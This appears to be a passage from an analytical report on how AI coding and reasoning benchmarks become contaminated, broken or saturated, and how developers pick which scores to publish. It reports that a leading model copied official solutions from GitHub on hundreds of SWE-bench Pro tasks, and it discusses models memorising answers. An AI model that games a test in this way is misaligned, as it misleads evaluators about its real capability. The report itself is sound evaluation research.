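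To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every task: its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 knew the official solution and had 15 turns to coax details out of the other model. A separate AI judge checked that it had not given too much away. All three models reproduced parts of some tasks:

- GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for a login problem after seeing a fragment of the report.
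- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and the function that one fix had changed, and quoted a comment from the code word for word.
- Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a new rule for valid usernames from little more than the task's ID.

These examples are strong evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks or their solutions in training. But OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model could recall, so we can't tell from the examples how much contamination raised the scores.

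OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same, so readers could no longer use this test to compare its newer models with rivals' models. However, OpenAI published the audit's method and several of the faulty tasks, which gives outsiders much more to check than if it had only said the test was saturated.

### Scores above the supposed ceiling

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) point out in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* that developers often keep using tests that have been criticised. Soon after OpenAI's audit, Anthropic reported 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that only selected partners could use. It reported 95.5% for the model's successor, Claude Mythos 5.

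Both scores are far above 84%, so that was not a hard limit. OpenAI's reviewers judged 82 tasks faulty. Even if Mythos 5 solved all 418 others, it must have passed about 60 of those 82, so most of them can be passed.

One possible explanation is that the reviewers judged some tasks too harshly. A capable model may also work out what the tests require from the surrounding code, or guess it from the habits of the project's developers, which is arguably a useful skill. Or the model may remember the official fix.

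Anthropic investigated whether memorisation explained Claude Mythos Preview's higher scores on SWE-bench. It had a Claude model compare each solution with the official one and estimate the probability that the solution came from memory, paying attention to copied code and distinctive comments. It then recalculated the scores without any task on which this probability passed a threshold for at least one of the compared models. The main threshold removed 8–15% of the tasks from each of three SWE-bench variants. Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6, which had been 13.1 points on SWE-bench Verified, shrank by at most 3.5 points on any of the three. Anthropic also saw gains on internal tests that were not in the training data, and concluded that memorisation does not explain the improvement.

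That is good evidence that most of the lead is real, but weaker evidence about the last few points. Anthropic itself says the pattern of scores is consistent with Mythos Preview having memorised some of the harder suspicious tasks, which the older models failed. A model can pass the `get_annotation` task by remembering just one name, which a search for copied code could easily miss.

Overly strict tests seem to be common outside the 138 audited tasks too. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, gave two AI judges the description and tests for each of the benchmark's 500 tasks and asked whether every reasonable fix would pass. They flagged a task's tests as too strict only if both judges answered no. On tasks whose status was already known, this method flagged 89% of the overly strict ones and 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 117 of the 500 tasks (23%). On average, the top 30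 public entries on the benchmark's leaderboard solved 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others.

A low pass rate could mean that the flagged tasks are harder. Aggarwal and Hu therefore had an AI model loosen the tests and reran 2,186 failed solutions, of which 61% passed. When they forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed solutions passed, so some of the effect comes from making a test easier. Loosened tests can also let wrong solutions through. Crediting all the newly passing solutions would give each leading entry another 33 to 60 tasks, which Aggarwal and Hu treat as an upper bound.

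The tests also err in the other direction, by accepting wrong solutions. Aggarwal and Hu cite work by Yu and colleagues (2026), whose stronger tests rejected about 20% of the solutions that the original tests had accepted. An average leading entry passes about 373 tasks, so at that rate it would lose about 75. That is more than the 60 it could gain at most, so the scores may on balance be too high, even though many correct solutions fail.

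To reach 95.5%, Mythos 5 must have passed at least 94 of the 117 flagged tasks, or about 80%. Newer models are much better at meeting requirements that the task doesn't state. Aggarwal and Hu suggest testing whether models can produce the missing details from the report, with and without access to the code, and comparing models released at different times. Until someone does this, a small lead near the top is hard to interpret. The 1.6-point gap between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 is eight tasks, and could come entirely from the flagged ones.

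### Repairing SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, a set of 731 public tasks that usually require larger code changes. The top score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI reported in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of these tasks were broken too, and withdrew its recommendation.

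An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then examined them under a researcher's supervision and judged 200 to be broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, human engineers, five to a task, put the number at 249, or 34.1%. These are percentages of the whole benchmark, so the comparable figure for SWE-bench Verified is 16.4%, not 59.4%. Subtracting 30% from 100% would again give too low a ceiling, because some of the broken tasks have tests so weak that they accept incomplete solutions. The engineers chose this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark.

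Scale AI, the company behind SWE-bench Pro, repaired the benchmark together with the AI developer Reflection AI. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, describe how 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing tasks that AI audits had flagged. If the tests required something that the instructions left out, the engineers added it to the instructions. A second engineer, who had not seen the original task or its solution, then had to solve the task from the new text. If the fault lay in the tests themselves, the team usually removed the task. In all, it repaired 391 tasks and removed 89:

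| Main fault | Repaired | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Grading software or computing environment | 228 | 19 |
| Tests require something the instructions don't state | 119 | 22 |
| Tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| Instructions give away part of the solution or tests | 18 | 4 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

The total of 480 tasks, or 66%, is not an error rate, because for 223 of them the team changed only files used in grading. It often did this so that the software would run only the relevant tests instead of a project's whole collection.

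Claude Opus 5 solves all but four of the 642 remaining tasks, or 99.4%. Anthropic had reported 80.3% for Mythos 5 on the original version. These are different models on partly different tasks, so the 19-point difference doesn't measure the effect of the repairs. Results on individual tasks are better evidence of that effect. Of 27 tasks with repaired instructions, 18 had been failed by every system that Dan and colleagues tried on the old version. After the repairs, 15 were solved by all the leading systems. More detailed instructions also make a task easier, but here they mostly supplied facts that the tests already required.

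Mythos Preview's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, rose from 82% to 92.1% when Anthropic ran the test with the maintainers' corrections and about four times the usual time limit. GPT-5.4's score rose from 68.3% to 75.3%. More than half of Mythos Preview's missing points therefore came from errors in the test or from its time limit, though the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. The gap between the two models also grew, from 13.7 to 16.8 points.

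Repairs can also lower scores. While working on SWE-bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied official solutions from GitHub, the website that hosts the projects, on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of them. The 114 lost tasks equal almost 16 points on the original benchmark. The new version cuts off internet access during the task, but a model could still remember a solution, since all the official solutions are older than the models.

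With most of its faults fixed, the benchmark is saturated at the top. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 differ by two tasks, and Dan and colleagues say that such small differences between the strongest systems don't reflect differences in capability. The test still separates weaker models, which score as low as 87.2%. On the 51 hardest tasks, scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%, but even these tasks don't separate the top four.

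## How quickly do benchmarks saturate, and what delays it?

Some benchmarks, such as SWE-bench Pro, go from low scores to high ones within months, while others take years. When MATH, a collection of competition problems, appeared in March 2021, the best score was 6.9%, according to Akhtar and colleagues. By 2025 the best score on MATH-500, which is drawn from MATH, was 99.2%. Scores on GPQA Diamond took about three years to rise from 38.8%, GPT-4's score in November 2023, to 96.0%.

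The table gives recent high scores on seven benchmarks and the distance between leading models.

| Benchmark | Recent high score | Distance between leading models |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (repaired version) | 99.4% | Two tasks between Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 |
| MATH-500 | 99.2% | 1.0 point between first and fifth |
| GPQA Diamond | 96.0% | 2.3 points between first and fifth in OpenAI's table |
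| Humanity's Last Exam | 65.0% | Claude Fable 5.1 is 7.8 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% or 99.9% | Both scores are GPT-6 Astra's, with different scaffolds |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 49.1% | Claude Fable 5.2 is 6.3 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra |
| Remote Labor Index | 41.3% | Claude Fable 5.2 is about 20 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra |

Scores on new tests don't always start near zero. The coding company Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0 in late October 2026 to test whether a project's maintainers would accept a model's code. Two weeks later, the best published score was 49.1%.

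The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. The version released two months earlier had scored 17.9%, according to Vonk's *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* (2026).

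If scores follow a logistic curve, raising the top score on this test from 41.3% to 95% takes about as much extra capability as raising it from 2.5% to 41.3%. If capability keeps growing at the average rate of those thirteen months, the top score will reach 95% around the end of 2027. At the rate of the last two months, it would take about half a year. Both estimates are rough because the 2.5% and the 41.3% come from different testers (Anthropic measured its own models) and because nobody knows the test's highest achievable score.

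### Sixty benchmarks in one snapshot

Akhtar and colleagues looked for patterns across 60 text benchmarks. They started with the 190 benchmarks used in 61 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and other developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. A search of highly cited papers added only two more. They kept only benchmarks with public documentation, a clear scoring procedure and a reasonably current leaderboard, and those from developers' reports had to appear in at least five reports. They then added some benchmarks, such as multilingual tests, to fill gaps. A team of 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's properties and top five scores, and every entry got a second review.

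On their saturation index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, and 14 of those were in the very high category. The exact count means little, because it depends heavily on how the index treats test size. It is also a snapshot, mostly of scores from 2025. The top five scores on GPQA Diamond then ran from 82.9% to 87.7%, which gives an index of about 0.88 (high). The top five in OpenAI's 2026 table give 0.93 (very high). (The data sheet lists 564 questions for GPQA Diamond, not 198, but the index falls in the "high" category with either number.)

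In Akhtar and colleagues' snapshot, 54.5% of benchmarks more than five years old were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those released within the past two years. They say this trend is not statistically significant. If their three age groups are of similar size, the 12-point difference has a standard error of about 15 points. A snapshot also can't show how long each benchmark took to saturate.

The sample may also understate the effect of age. If developers stopped running a test after it saturated, the test would probably have no current leaderboard, and Akhtar and colleagues would have left it out. The leaderboard scores for the benchmarks they kept may also be selectively reported.

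### What predicted saturation

Akhtar and colleagues tested six common beliefs about what makes a benchmark saturate. One is about templated tests, which reuse a fixed pattern such as "What is the capital of …?"

| Belief | Benchmarks compared | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Public tests saturate faster than private ones | 56 public, 4 private | No meaningful difference |
| English-only tests saturate faster than multilingual ones | 44 English-only, 16 multilingual | English-only tests are more often saturated, but also 16 months older on average |
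| Tests written by people last longer than synthetic ones | Expert-made, crowdsourced and synthetic | Expert-made tests are less saturated than others of similar age; synthetic tests are too new to judge |
| Tests with fixed answer options saturate faster than open-ended ones | 28 fixed, 31 open-ended | No meaningful difference |
| Older and more popular tests saturate faster | All 60 | Saturation rises with age; popularity has no significant effect once age is taken into account |
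| Templated tests saturate faster than varied ones | 14 templated, 46 varied | No significant difference |

The finding on private tests is surprising, since hiding the items should at least keep them out of training data. But four private benchmarks are too few to show whether secrecy delays saturation. Even if none of the four had been saturated, a result that favourable would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Akhtar and colleagues advise benchmark makers not to rely on secrecy alone, which is good advice anyway because models can get better at a task without seeing the test.

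The evidence for expert-made tests is a little stronger, though age complicates that comparison too. Akhtar and colleagues name ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard as expert-made benchmarks that stayed unsaturated for a long time. But their entry for ARC-AGI cites both the original 2019 test and its harder 2025 successor, so ARC-AGI may have stayed unsaturated as much because it was replaced as because of how experts wrote the items.

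The 40 benchmarks with documented problems, such as wrong answers or contamination, were more often saturated than the other 20, but they were also about 20 months older on average. People have had more time to find faults in older tests, so this association doesn't show that faults cause saturation.

Larger tests had lower saturation, partly because the formula gives a lower index to a test with more items when the gap between the top models is the same. If a test with an index of 0.90 is expanded to 16 times as many items, its index falls to 0.66 even if every model's score stays the same. The larger test does measure the gap more precisely, but the finding doesn't mean that scores on large tests take longer to reach the ceiling.

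Akhtar and colleagues also fitted a regression that included all these properties. Age and test size had the most consistent effects, and the model explained 88% of the variation in the index. That is surprisingly high given that age alone shows no significant trend. The model probably fits some of the noise, because it uses nine kinds of predictor, with interactions between some of them, on only 60 benchmarks.

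Akhtar and colleagues suggest that a benchmark's age matters because developers repeatedly optimise their models against the same fixed test, although they acknowledge that their data can't establish the cause. A simpler explanation is that models improve in general, so a test that was hard for the models of 2021 is easy for those of 2025 even if nobody trained for it. If developers have optimised for particular questions, new questions of the same difficulty will restore the test, but if models have become better at the task, the new questions must be harder.

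### Larger, harder and fresher tests

LiveBench and LiveCodeBench already get new questions regularly, yet both were among the more saturated benchmarks in the 2025 snapshot. New questions protect a test against contamination, but they don't necessarily make it harder or better at distinguishing between models. Akhtar and colleagues recommend regular renewal and cite Dynabench, a platform where people try to write questions that current models get wrong, as a design that resists saturation. But Dynabench was not among the 60 benchmarks they measured, so their data offer little direct support for this advice.

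A larger test can separate models that are closer together, but it costs more to run. On FrontierCode 2.0, Claude Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 per task at high effort and $44.70 at its maximum setting, according to Franzen. At those prices, one run of a 1,000-task benchmark would cost about $6,700 or $45,000, before any repeats to reduce noise.

The mix of difficulty affects how long a test stays useful. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the capability of 179 models and the difficulty of 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They assume that a model with capability *C* has an expected score of

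σ( *α* ( *C* − *D* ) )

on a benchmark of difficulty *D*, where σ is the logistic function. The slope *α* is lower when the benchmark's tasks vary more in difficulty. The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year.

Under this model, the top score goes from 10% to 90% when capability rises by about 4.4/*α* units, which takes 8/*α* years at that rate. A test with a slope of 4 would spend two years in this range, and one with a slope of 2 would spend four. With a wide mix of item difficulties, fewer items are near the leading models' level at any one time, so doubling a test's life this way takes roughly twice as many items to keep the same resolution.

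Making every item harder also delays saturation, but a test can be too hard to be useful. Ho and colleagues note that the first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, although GPT-2 is much more capable. They also think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have scored well enough on them to locate the steep part of the curve. Those benchmarks may therefore saturate sooner than the estimates suggest.

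Hard questions are also more difficult to write and check. A benchmark that accepts only questions current models fail will also collect questions whose answer keys are wrong, as happened with Humanity's Last Exam.

### Comparing scores after a test changes

Renewing a benchmark makes it harder to compare old and new models, because their scores come from different tasks. METR's measurements of AI time horizons are an example. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Most of METR's original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR enlarged the set in January, but it was already nearly saturated by February.

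Time horizon estimates became very imprecise because few tasks were too hard for the models. The blog post *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The set had only 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The upper end of the interval is more than 12 times the lower end, a difference of over a year of progress if time horizons double every four months.

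METR tried to preserve the trend when it changed the tasks. It did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the January set, so METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) combines their old estimates with new ones for later models. In the combined trend, the time horizon doubles every 196 days, the same as in the old trend. This is reassuring, but both trends use the same estimates for the earliest models, which have a large influence on the slope.

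When a benchmark adds longer tasks, equal multiples of task length may not be equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly changed between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, equal multiples of length added about the same difficulty. A set of tasks that starts at a different length can therefore give a different growth rate for the same models. Fithian recommends rechecking the relationship between task length and difficulty whenever a benchmark adds longer tasks.

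Human times are less certain for long tasks too. METR averages the successful human attempts, and uses an estimate if nobody succeeded. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much this matters:

- Including the uncertainty in human times widened the confidence intervals for time horizons by 14%.
- Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28–47%.
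- A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the growth rate is much more reliable than any model's exact horizon. One untested possibility is that stronger people attempted the harder tasks, in which case their times would understate the length of those tasks and the doubling time could also be wrong.

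METR changed the tasks again in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities models need for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. The update added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, along with more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks leave plenty of room for improvement, but they need expert graders, who are expensive and don't always agree.

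Another way to compare models across changing tests is to link the tests statistically. Ho and colleagues built a scale that can compare two models with no benchmark in common, provided that enough other models' results connect the benchmarks used. A harder test can then replace a saturated one without breaking the trend. The scale's estimates also matched METR's time horizons fairly well, explaining 85% of the variation in the logarithms of those horizons.

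The scale's main weakness is its assumption that one number describes a model's capability. Several Claude models did better than the scale predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. A model's position on the scale can therefore depend on which tests it was scored on. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores, covering about a fifth of the possible combinations of model and benchmark. Some of those scores came from outside sources, so if developers tend to publish the results that favour them, the scale will overrate their models. Linking tests this way makes up for missing scores only if the reasons they are missing are unrelated to how high or low they would be.

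### When saturation is good news

Saturation can be a sign that models have mastered a task, provided the test is valid and the top scores are close to its ceiling. MATH-500 is a plausible example, although Akhtar and colleagues list contamination as a known problem with it. The leading models' closely matched scores on LiveBench don't show mastery, because those models still failed a fifth of the test.

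Testing models on new items of the same kind and difficulty is the best way to check whether they have mastered the task or only the test. If their scores stay high, they have probably mastered the task. If the scores fall, the models may have memorised the old items, or the new items may be harder. Either could explain GPT-6 Astra's lower score on the newer version of ExploitBench.

A high average can also hide a weakness. If 50 items in a 1,000-item test cover one topic, a model that fails 20 of them and answers everything else correctly will still score 98%. Akhtar and colleagues recommend reporting results for separate skills partly for this reason.

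Mastery also depends on how reliable a model needs to be. A model with a 1% error rate has a 13% chance of a perfect score on a 200-item test. That error rate may be fine for homework help but far too high for software that runs thousands of times a day. A test long enough to show that models are good at a task may therefore be too short to show that they are safe to use unsupervised.

Once several models can do a task well enough, a buyer can choose between them on price or speed. Similar scores can help a buyer make that choice even on an unsaturated test. On FrontierCode 2.0, Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort scored 45.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort scored 45.5%, but Franzen reports that Opus cost almost twice as much per task.

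A saturated benchmark can still be a cheap way to check that a new model hasn't become worse, but it no longer needs to be prominent in comparisons of the strongest models. Akhtar and colleagues advise benchmark makers to decide in advance when they will revise or retire a test. If a developer dropped a benchmark under such a rule, readers would have less reason to suspect the developer of hiding a poor score.

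## Which benchmarks do developers choose to publish?

Developers decide which tests to include in each release announcement. Baack and colleagues read the main announcements of 139 model releases from 2025, by 11 developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and recorded every benchmark mentioned. They found 231 benchmarks in total, but developers mentioned none for 27 of the releases.

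### A year of announcements

Most of the 231 benchmarks (146, or 63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. About 17 appeared in announcements from six or more of the 11 developers. The most frequent was AIME 2025, a set of competition maths problems, which appeared in 46.8% of the announcements analysed. Two announcements picked at random would both include it only about 22% of the time. The tenth most frequent benchmark appeared in 24.5% of announcements and the fifteenth in 16.0%. The announcement percentages fit a total of 94 announcements, presumably because Baack and colleagues counted the different sizes of a model as one release.

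Some of this variety is harmless. The survey includes models that produce images, audio or video, and a maths score isn't relevant to a video generator. More than a quarter of the benchmarks came out during 2025, so developers had little time to adopt the latest ones. Developers also favoured different tests for different kinds of model. LiveCodeBench was the most popular benchmark for open-weight models, which anyone can download, but ranked 14th for closed ones.

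Developers may present the same benchmark as a test of different things. LiveCodeBench describes itself as a coding test, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning. xAI moved it from "coding" to "cost-efficient intelligence", and Alibaba has listed it under "text". These labels can hide a gap in a developer's results, because a developer with no good result on a reasoning test can still report a score under "reasoning".

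In 36 cases, a developer tested its own model on a benchmark it had helped create. About half of those benchmarks dated from 2025, and OpenAI alone used ten of its own. Developers often have a good reason to write a new test, since no public one may exist for a new ability. But they then choose the tasks and the scoring rule while knowing what their models do well.

Criticism of a benchmark doesn't seem to put developers off much. More than 60% of the mentions of Humanity's Last Exam came after FutureHouse reported errors in its chemistry and biology questions in July 2025. This is limited evidence, because the test was new that year and steady use would also have put roughly half of the mentions after the criticism. FutureHouse had also checked only part of the test, so a developer could reasonably have kept using it with a note about the faulty items.

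The survey covers announcements but not system cards, so a result missing from an announcement may still be public. It also can't include tests that developers ran but never published. Developers who picked benchmarks at random from a long list would produce much the same fragmentation without any bias. The survey is therefore good evidence that announcements are hard to compare, but it doesn't show that developers hid bad results.

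### Publishing 8 tests of 20

To see how much the choice of tests could matter, suppose that a new model is exactly as good as its main rival on each of 20 tests. Its measured lead on each test still varies by chance around zero, with a standard deviation of 3 points. That is about right for two models that both score 90% on a 200-item test, if their errors are unrelated. The developer then publishes results from only the 8 tests on which its model did best against the rival.

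The average published lead is then about 2.8 points, although the true lead is zero. If you draw 20 numbers from a normal distribution, the largest will on average be 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, and the eighth largest 0.31. The eight largest average 0.93 standard deviations, which is 2.8 points here. For a large number of tests, the average is

*σ* · *φ*(*z*) / *s*,

where *σ* is the standard deviation, *s* is the share of tests published, *z* is the point on the normal curve with a share *s* of the area above it, and *φ*(*z*) is the height of the curve at that point. With *s* = 0.4 this gives 2.9 points.

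| Tests published, out of 20 | Average published lead (points) |
|---|---|
| All 20 | 0.0 |
| Best 16 | 1.0 |
| Best 12 | 1.9 |
| Best 8 | 2.8 |
| Best 4 | 4.0 |
| Best 1 | 5.6 |

Leaving out only the four worst results creates a lead of one point. There is an 87% chance that at least 8 of the 20 measured leads are above zero, which would let the developer publish a table containing only wins. Ordinary error bars don't account for this selection. A reader who assumes the eight results weren't selected would calculate a standard error of about 1.1 points for their average, so a lead of 2.8 points would appear to be 2.6 standard errors above zero.

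A marketing team that asks in good faith for "the tests that show what the model is good at" will make the same selection. If the developer picks the eight tests before it sees any results, the expected lead is zero again.

Real models also have different strengths. Suppose the two models are equal on average, but the true lead varies from test to test with a standard deviation of 4 points, on top of the 3 points of chance. The best 8 tests will then show an average lead of about 4.6 points. An outsider who repeats those 8 tests will find a lead of about 3.0 points, because only the part due to chance disappears. The repeat would therefore confirm most of the published lead, even though the models are equally good on average across all 20 tests.

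### Late-2026 announcements

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 between OpenAI's launches of GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* shows 14 benchmarks in 15 score lines, the same number of lines Franzen counted in the launch table. OpenAI published 40 rows for GPT-6 Astra.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
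| Benchmark rows | 40 | 14 |
| Rows with a score for another company's model | 27 | 11 |
| New model ahead of those models | 21 | 10 |
| Tied | 1 | 0 |
| New model behind | 5 | 1 |

(The Fable column counts the two scores on one benchmark, AA-Briefcase, as a single row, and includes a cybersecurity test on which each company's score comes from different tasks.)

Both companies lead in most of the rows they chose, which could reflect better models or a favourable choice of rows. OpenAI deserves some credit for including a row that gives reason for caution, the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, which combines ten tests. GPT-6 Astra scored 61.2 on the index, behind three Claude models with 65.7, 63.1 and 62.1, and only 0.3 points ahead of OpenAI's previous model. The gap between the two OpenAI models was much larger on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work on a computer,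 where they scored 64.6% and 22.4%. The index also depends on a choice of tests, but OpenAI didn't make that choice.

Developers select again when they decide which results to mention in the text of an announcement. OpenAI's announcement calls GPT-6 Astra "the best model for software engineering to date", but a Claude model leads in three of the six rows of its coding table, by 0.2, 0.4 and 1.2 points. The opening paragraph names three scores, all 98% or higher.

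Only three benchmarks appear in the same version in both companies' tables: Terminal-Bench-Science, Humanity's Last Exam and AutomationBench, which simulates office tasks. Both tables also include FrontierCode and OSWorld, but in different versions. FrontierCode 2.0 did not exist in September, so OpenAI could not have used it then.

For GPT-6.2 Astra and its cheaper sibling Sol, Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) names six of the benchmarks that OpenAI cited. Two of them, Terminal-Bench-Science and FrontierCode 2.0, are also in Anthropic's table. Only Terminal-Bench-Science connects all three launches, and it doesn't separate the models very well. Anthropic's table for Fable 5.1 gave standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points per model on this test, according to Vellum, a software company. If the errors are similar for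 Fable 5.2, its lead of 6.5 points over GPT-6 Astra is only a little more than one standard error of the difference, before any gain from pairing the items. (Anthropic's table is generous to its rival here. It credits GPT-6 Astra with 68.1%, which is 3.5 points more than OpenAI reported.)

Developers have replaced their tests quickly. Of the 15 most popular benchmarks in the 2025 survey, GPT-6 Astra's tables include only GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, and Fable 5.2's table includes only Humanity's Last Exam. Neither model's results include AIME 2025 or SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI had publicly withdrawn from. Most of the new tests require a model to complete a long piece of work instead of answering a question. Baack and colleagues had already seen this trend during 2025.

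The choice of test can also determine which company leads in a single field. Anthropic's robotics row uses RoboDojo Sim, which the company ran internally. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% and GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8%. On a different robotics test, Artificial Analysis put GPT-6.2 Astra at 79 and Fable 5.2 at 75. The two comparisons use different OpenAI models, so they don't contradict each other, but a reader who saw only one would get a very different impression of the two companies than a reader who saw only the other.

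OpenAI's claim to have the best model for scientists depends on the choice of benchmark too. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI supported the claim with new highs on Terminal-Bench-Science and the Vals Science Index. Artificial Analysis also found GPT-6.2 Astra ahead on Terminal-Bench-Science, but it found Fable 5.2 ahead on CritPt v2, which tests reasoning in physics.

Anthropic's table gives scores for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on 7 of its 14 benchmarks. Gemini beats Fable 5.2 on one of them, AutomationBench, by 53.9% to 51.4%. Anthropic chose those seven rows, so they aren't evidence of which results Google prefers to show. The Artificial Analysis index is better for comparing the three companies because it runs every model on the same tests. In November it ranked Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 60.

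Developers also present achievements that aren't benchmark results. Near the top, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes three working electronic devices that the models designed from scratch, two solved problems in the physics of black holes, and a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem completed in 30 hours. Such achievements can show abilities that existing tests are too easy to measure. But readers don't learn how many devices failed or how many problems the models tried, so they can't work out a success rate.

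### Dropped tests

Terminal-Bench 4.0 tests coding in a command-line environment. Anthropic reported it for Fable 5.1, which scored 55.8% against 42.0% for Fable 5, according to the IT company Fame Systems. The Fable 5.2 table omits the test, and the page gives no reason. Saturation is an unlikely explanation, since the highest score in OpenAI's September table was 57.9%, by GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic dropped a test on which Fable 5.1 had trailed GPT-6 Astra, but it may have preferred the two other demanding coding tests in the Fable 5.2 table.

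Developers may also publish no score on a relevant test. EconoTimes (2026) points out that OpenAI published no score for GPT-6 Astra on GDPval, which covers tasks from 44 occupations. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and its president called the launch the start of an "AGI era". GDPval would have been an obvious test of that claim. OpenAI included other tests of professional work in its announcement but didn't explain there why GDPval was missing.

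Once the leading developers stop publishing scores on a test, other developers can no longer use it to compare themselves with the leaders. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) compares published scores for Indian models with those for four leading models: GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, and the Chinese models Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. The best Indian results came from Sarvam-105B, which Sarvam AI trained from scratch in India.

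| Benchmark | Sarvam-105B | Best of the four leading models |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 98.6% | Not reported |
| MMLU | 90.6% | Not reported |
| MMLU-Pro | 81.7% | 91.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | 78.7% | 94.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (with tools) | 11.2% | 64.7% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Not reported | 92.5% |

Sarvam-105B, an Indian model, did best on the two tests that the leading developers no longer report. Its 98.6% on MATH-500 would have fit among the top five scores in Akhtar and colleagues' snapshot. On Humanity's Last Exam, it was 53.5 points behind the leaders. Depending on the benchmark, the model is level with the leaders, somewhat behind them or far behind.

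Sarvam AI published the 11.2% along with the 98.6%, so it did not report only its good results. The leading developers also had a fair reason to leave out MATH-500, because the test no longer separates their models. Still, the omission leaves governments and buyers with a shrinking set of shared tests for judging the Indian model.

Ten of the 12 organisations that India's government supports to build AI models had no published results in the areas that Agarwal and Jain covered. They warn against reading this as a lack of ability. "Not reported" can mean that nobody ran the test, that the developer ran it and didn't publish the score, that it left the test out for strategic reasons, or that the test didn't apply, and there is no way to tell which from the public record.

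### Innocent and strategic reasons

The same stated reason can be honest or convenient, and different evidence would help in each case.

| Reason | Innocent version | Strategic version | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation | The leading models all score near the ceiling | The new model slipped, and "saturated" is a convenient excuse | Whether the scores had bunched together before the release |
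| Faults | Many items have wrong keys or bad tests | The developer looks for faults only in tests it is losing | A published audit with examples that outsiders can check |
| Cost | A run takes too much money or time | The budget runs out only for unflattering tests | The price of the run compared with that of the published tests |
| Relevance | The test doesn't suit the model's purpose | The developer describes the purpose to suit the good scores | Whether it used the test for the previous model |
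| Refusals and access | Safeguards or data rules prevent a fair run | The developer could have tested a less restricted version | Refusal rates and results with fewer safeguards |

Relevance is the hardest of these to check from outside the company. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the new models as "a new standard for professional work". Tests of legal assignments and multistep professional tasks fit that description well, but a company can write such a description after seeing the scores.

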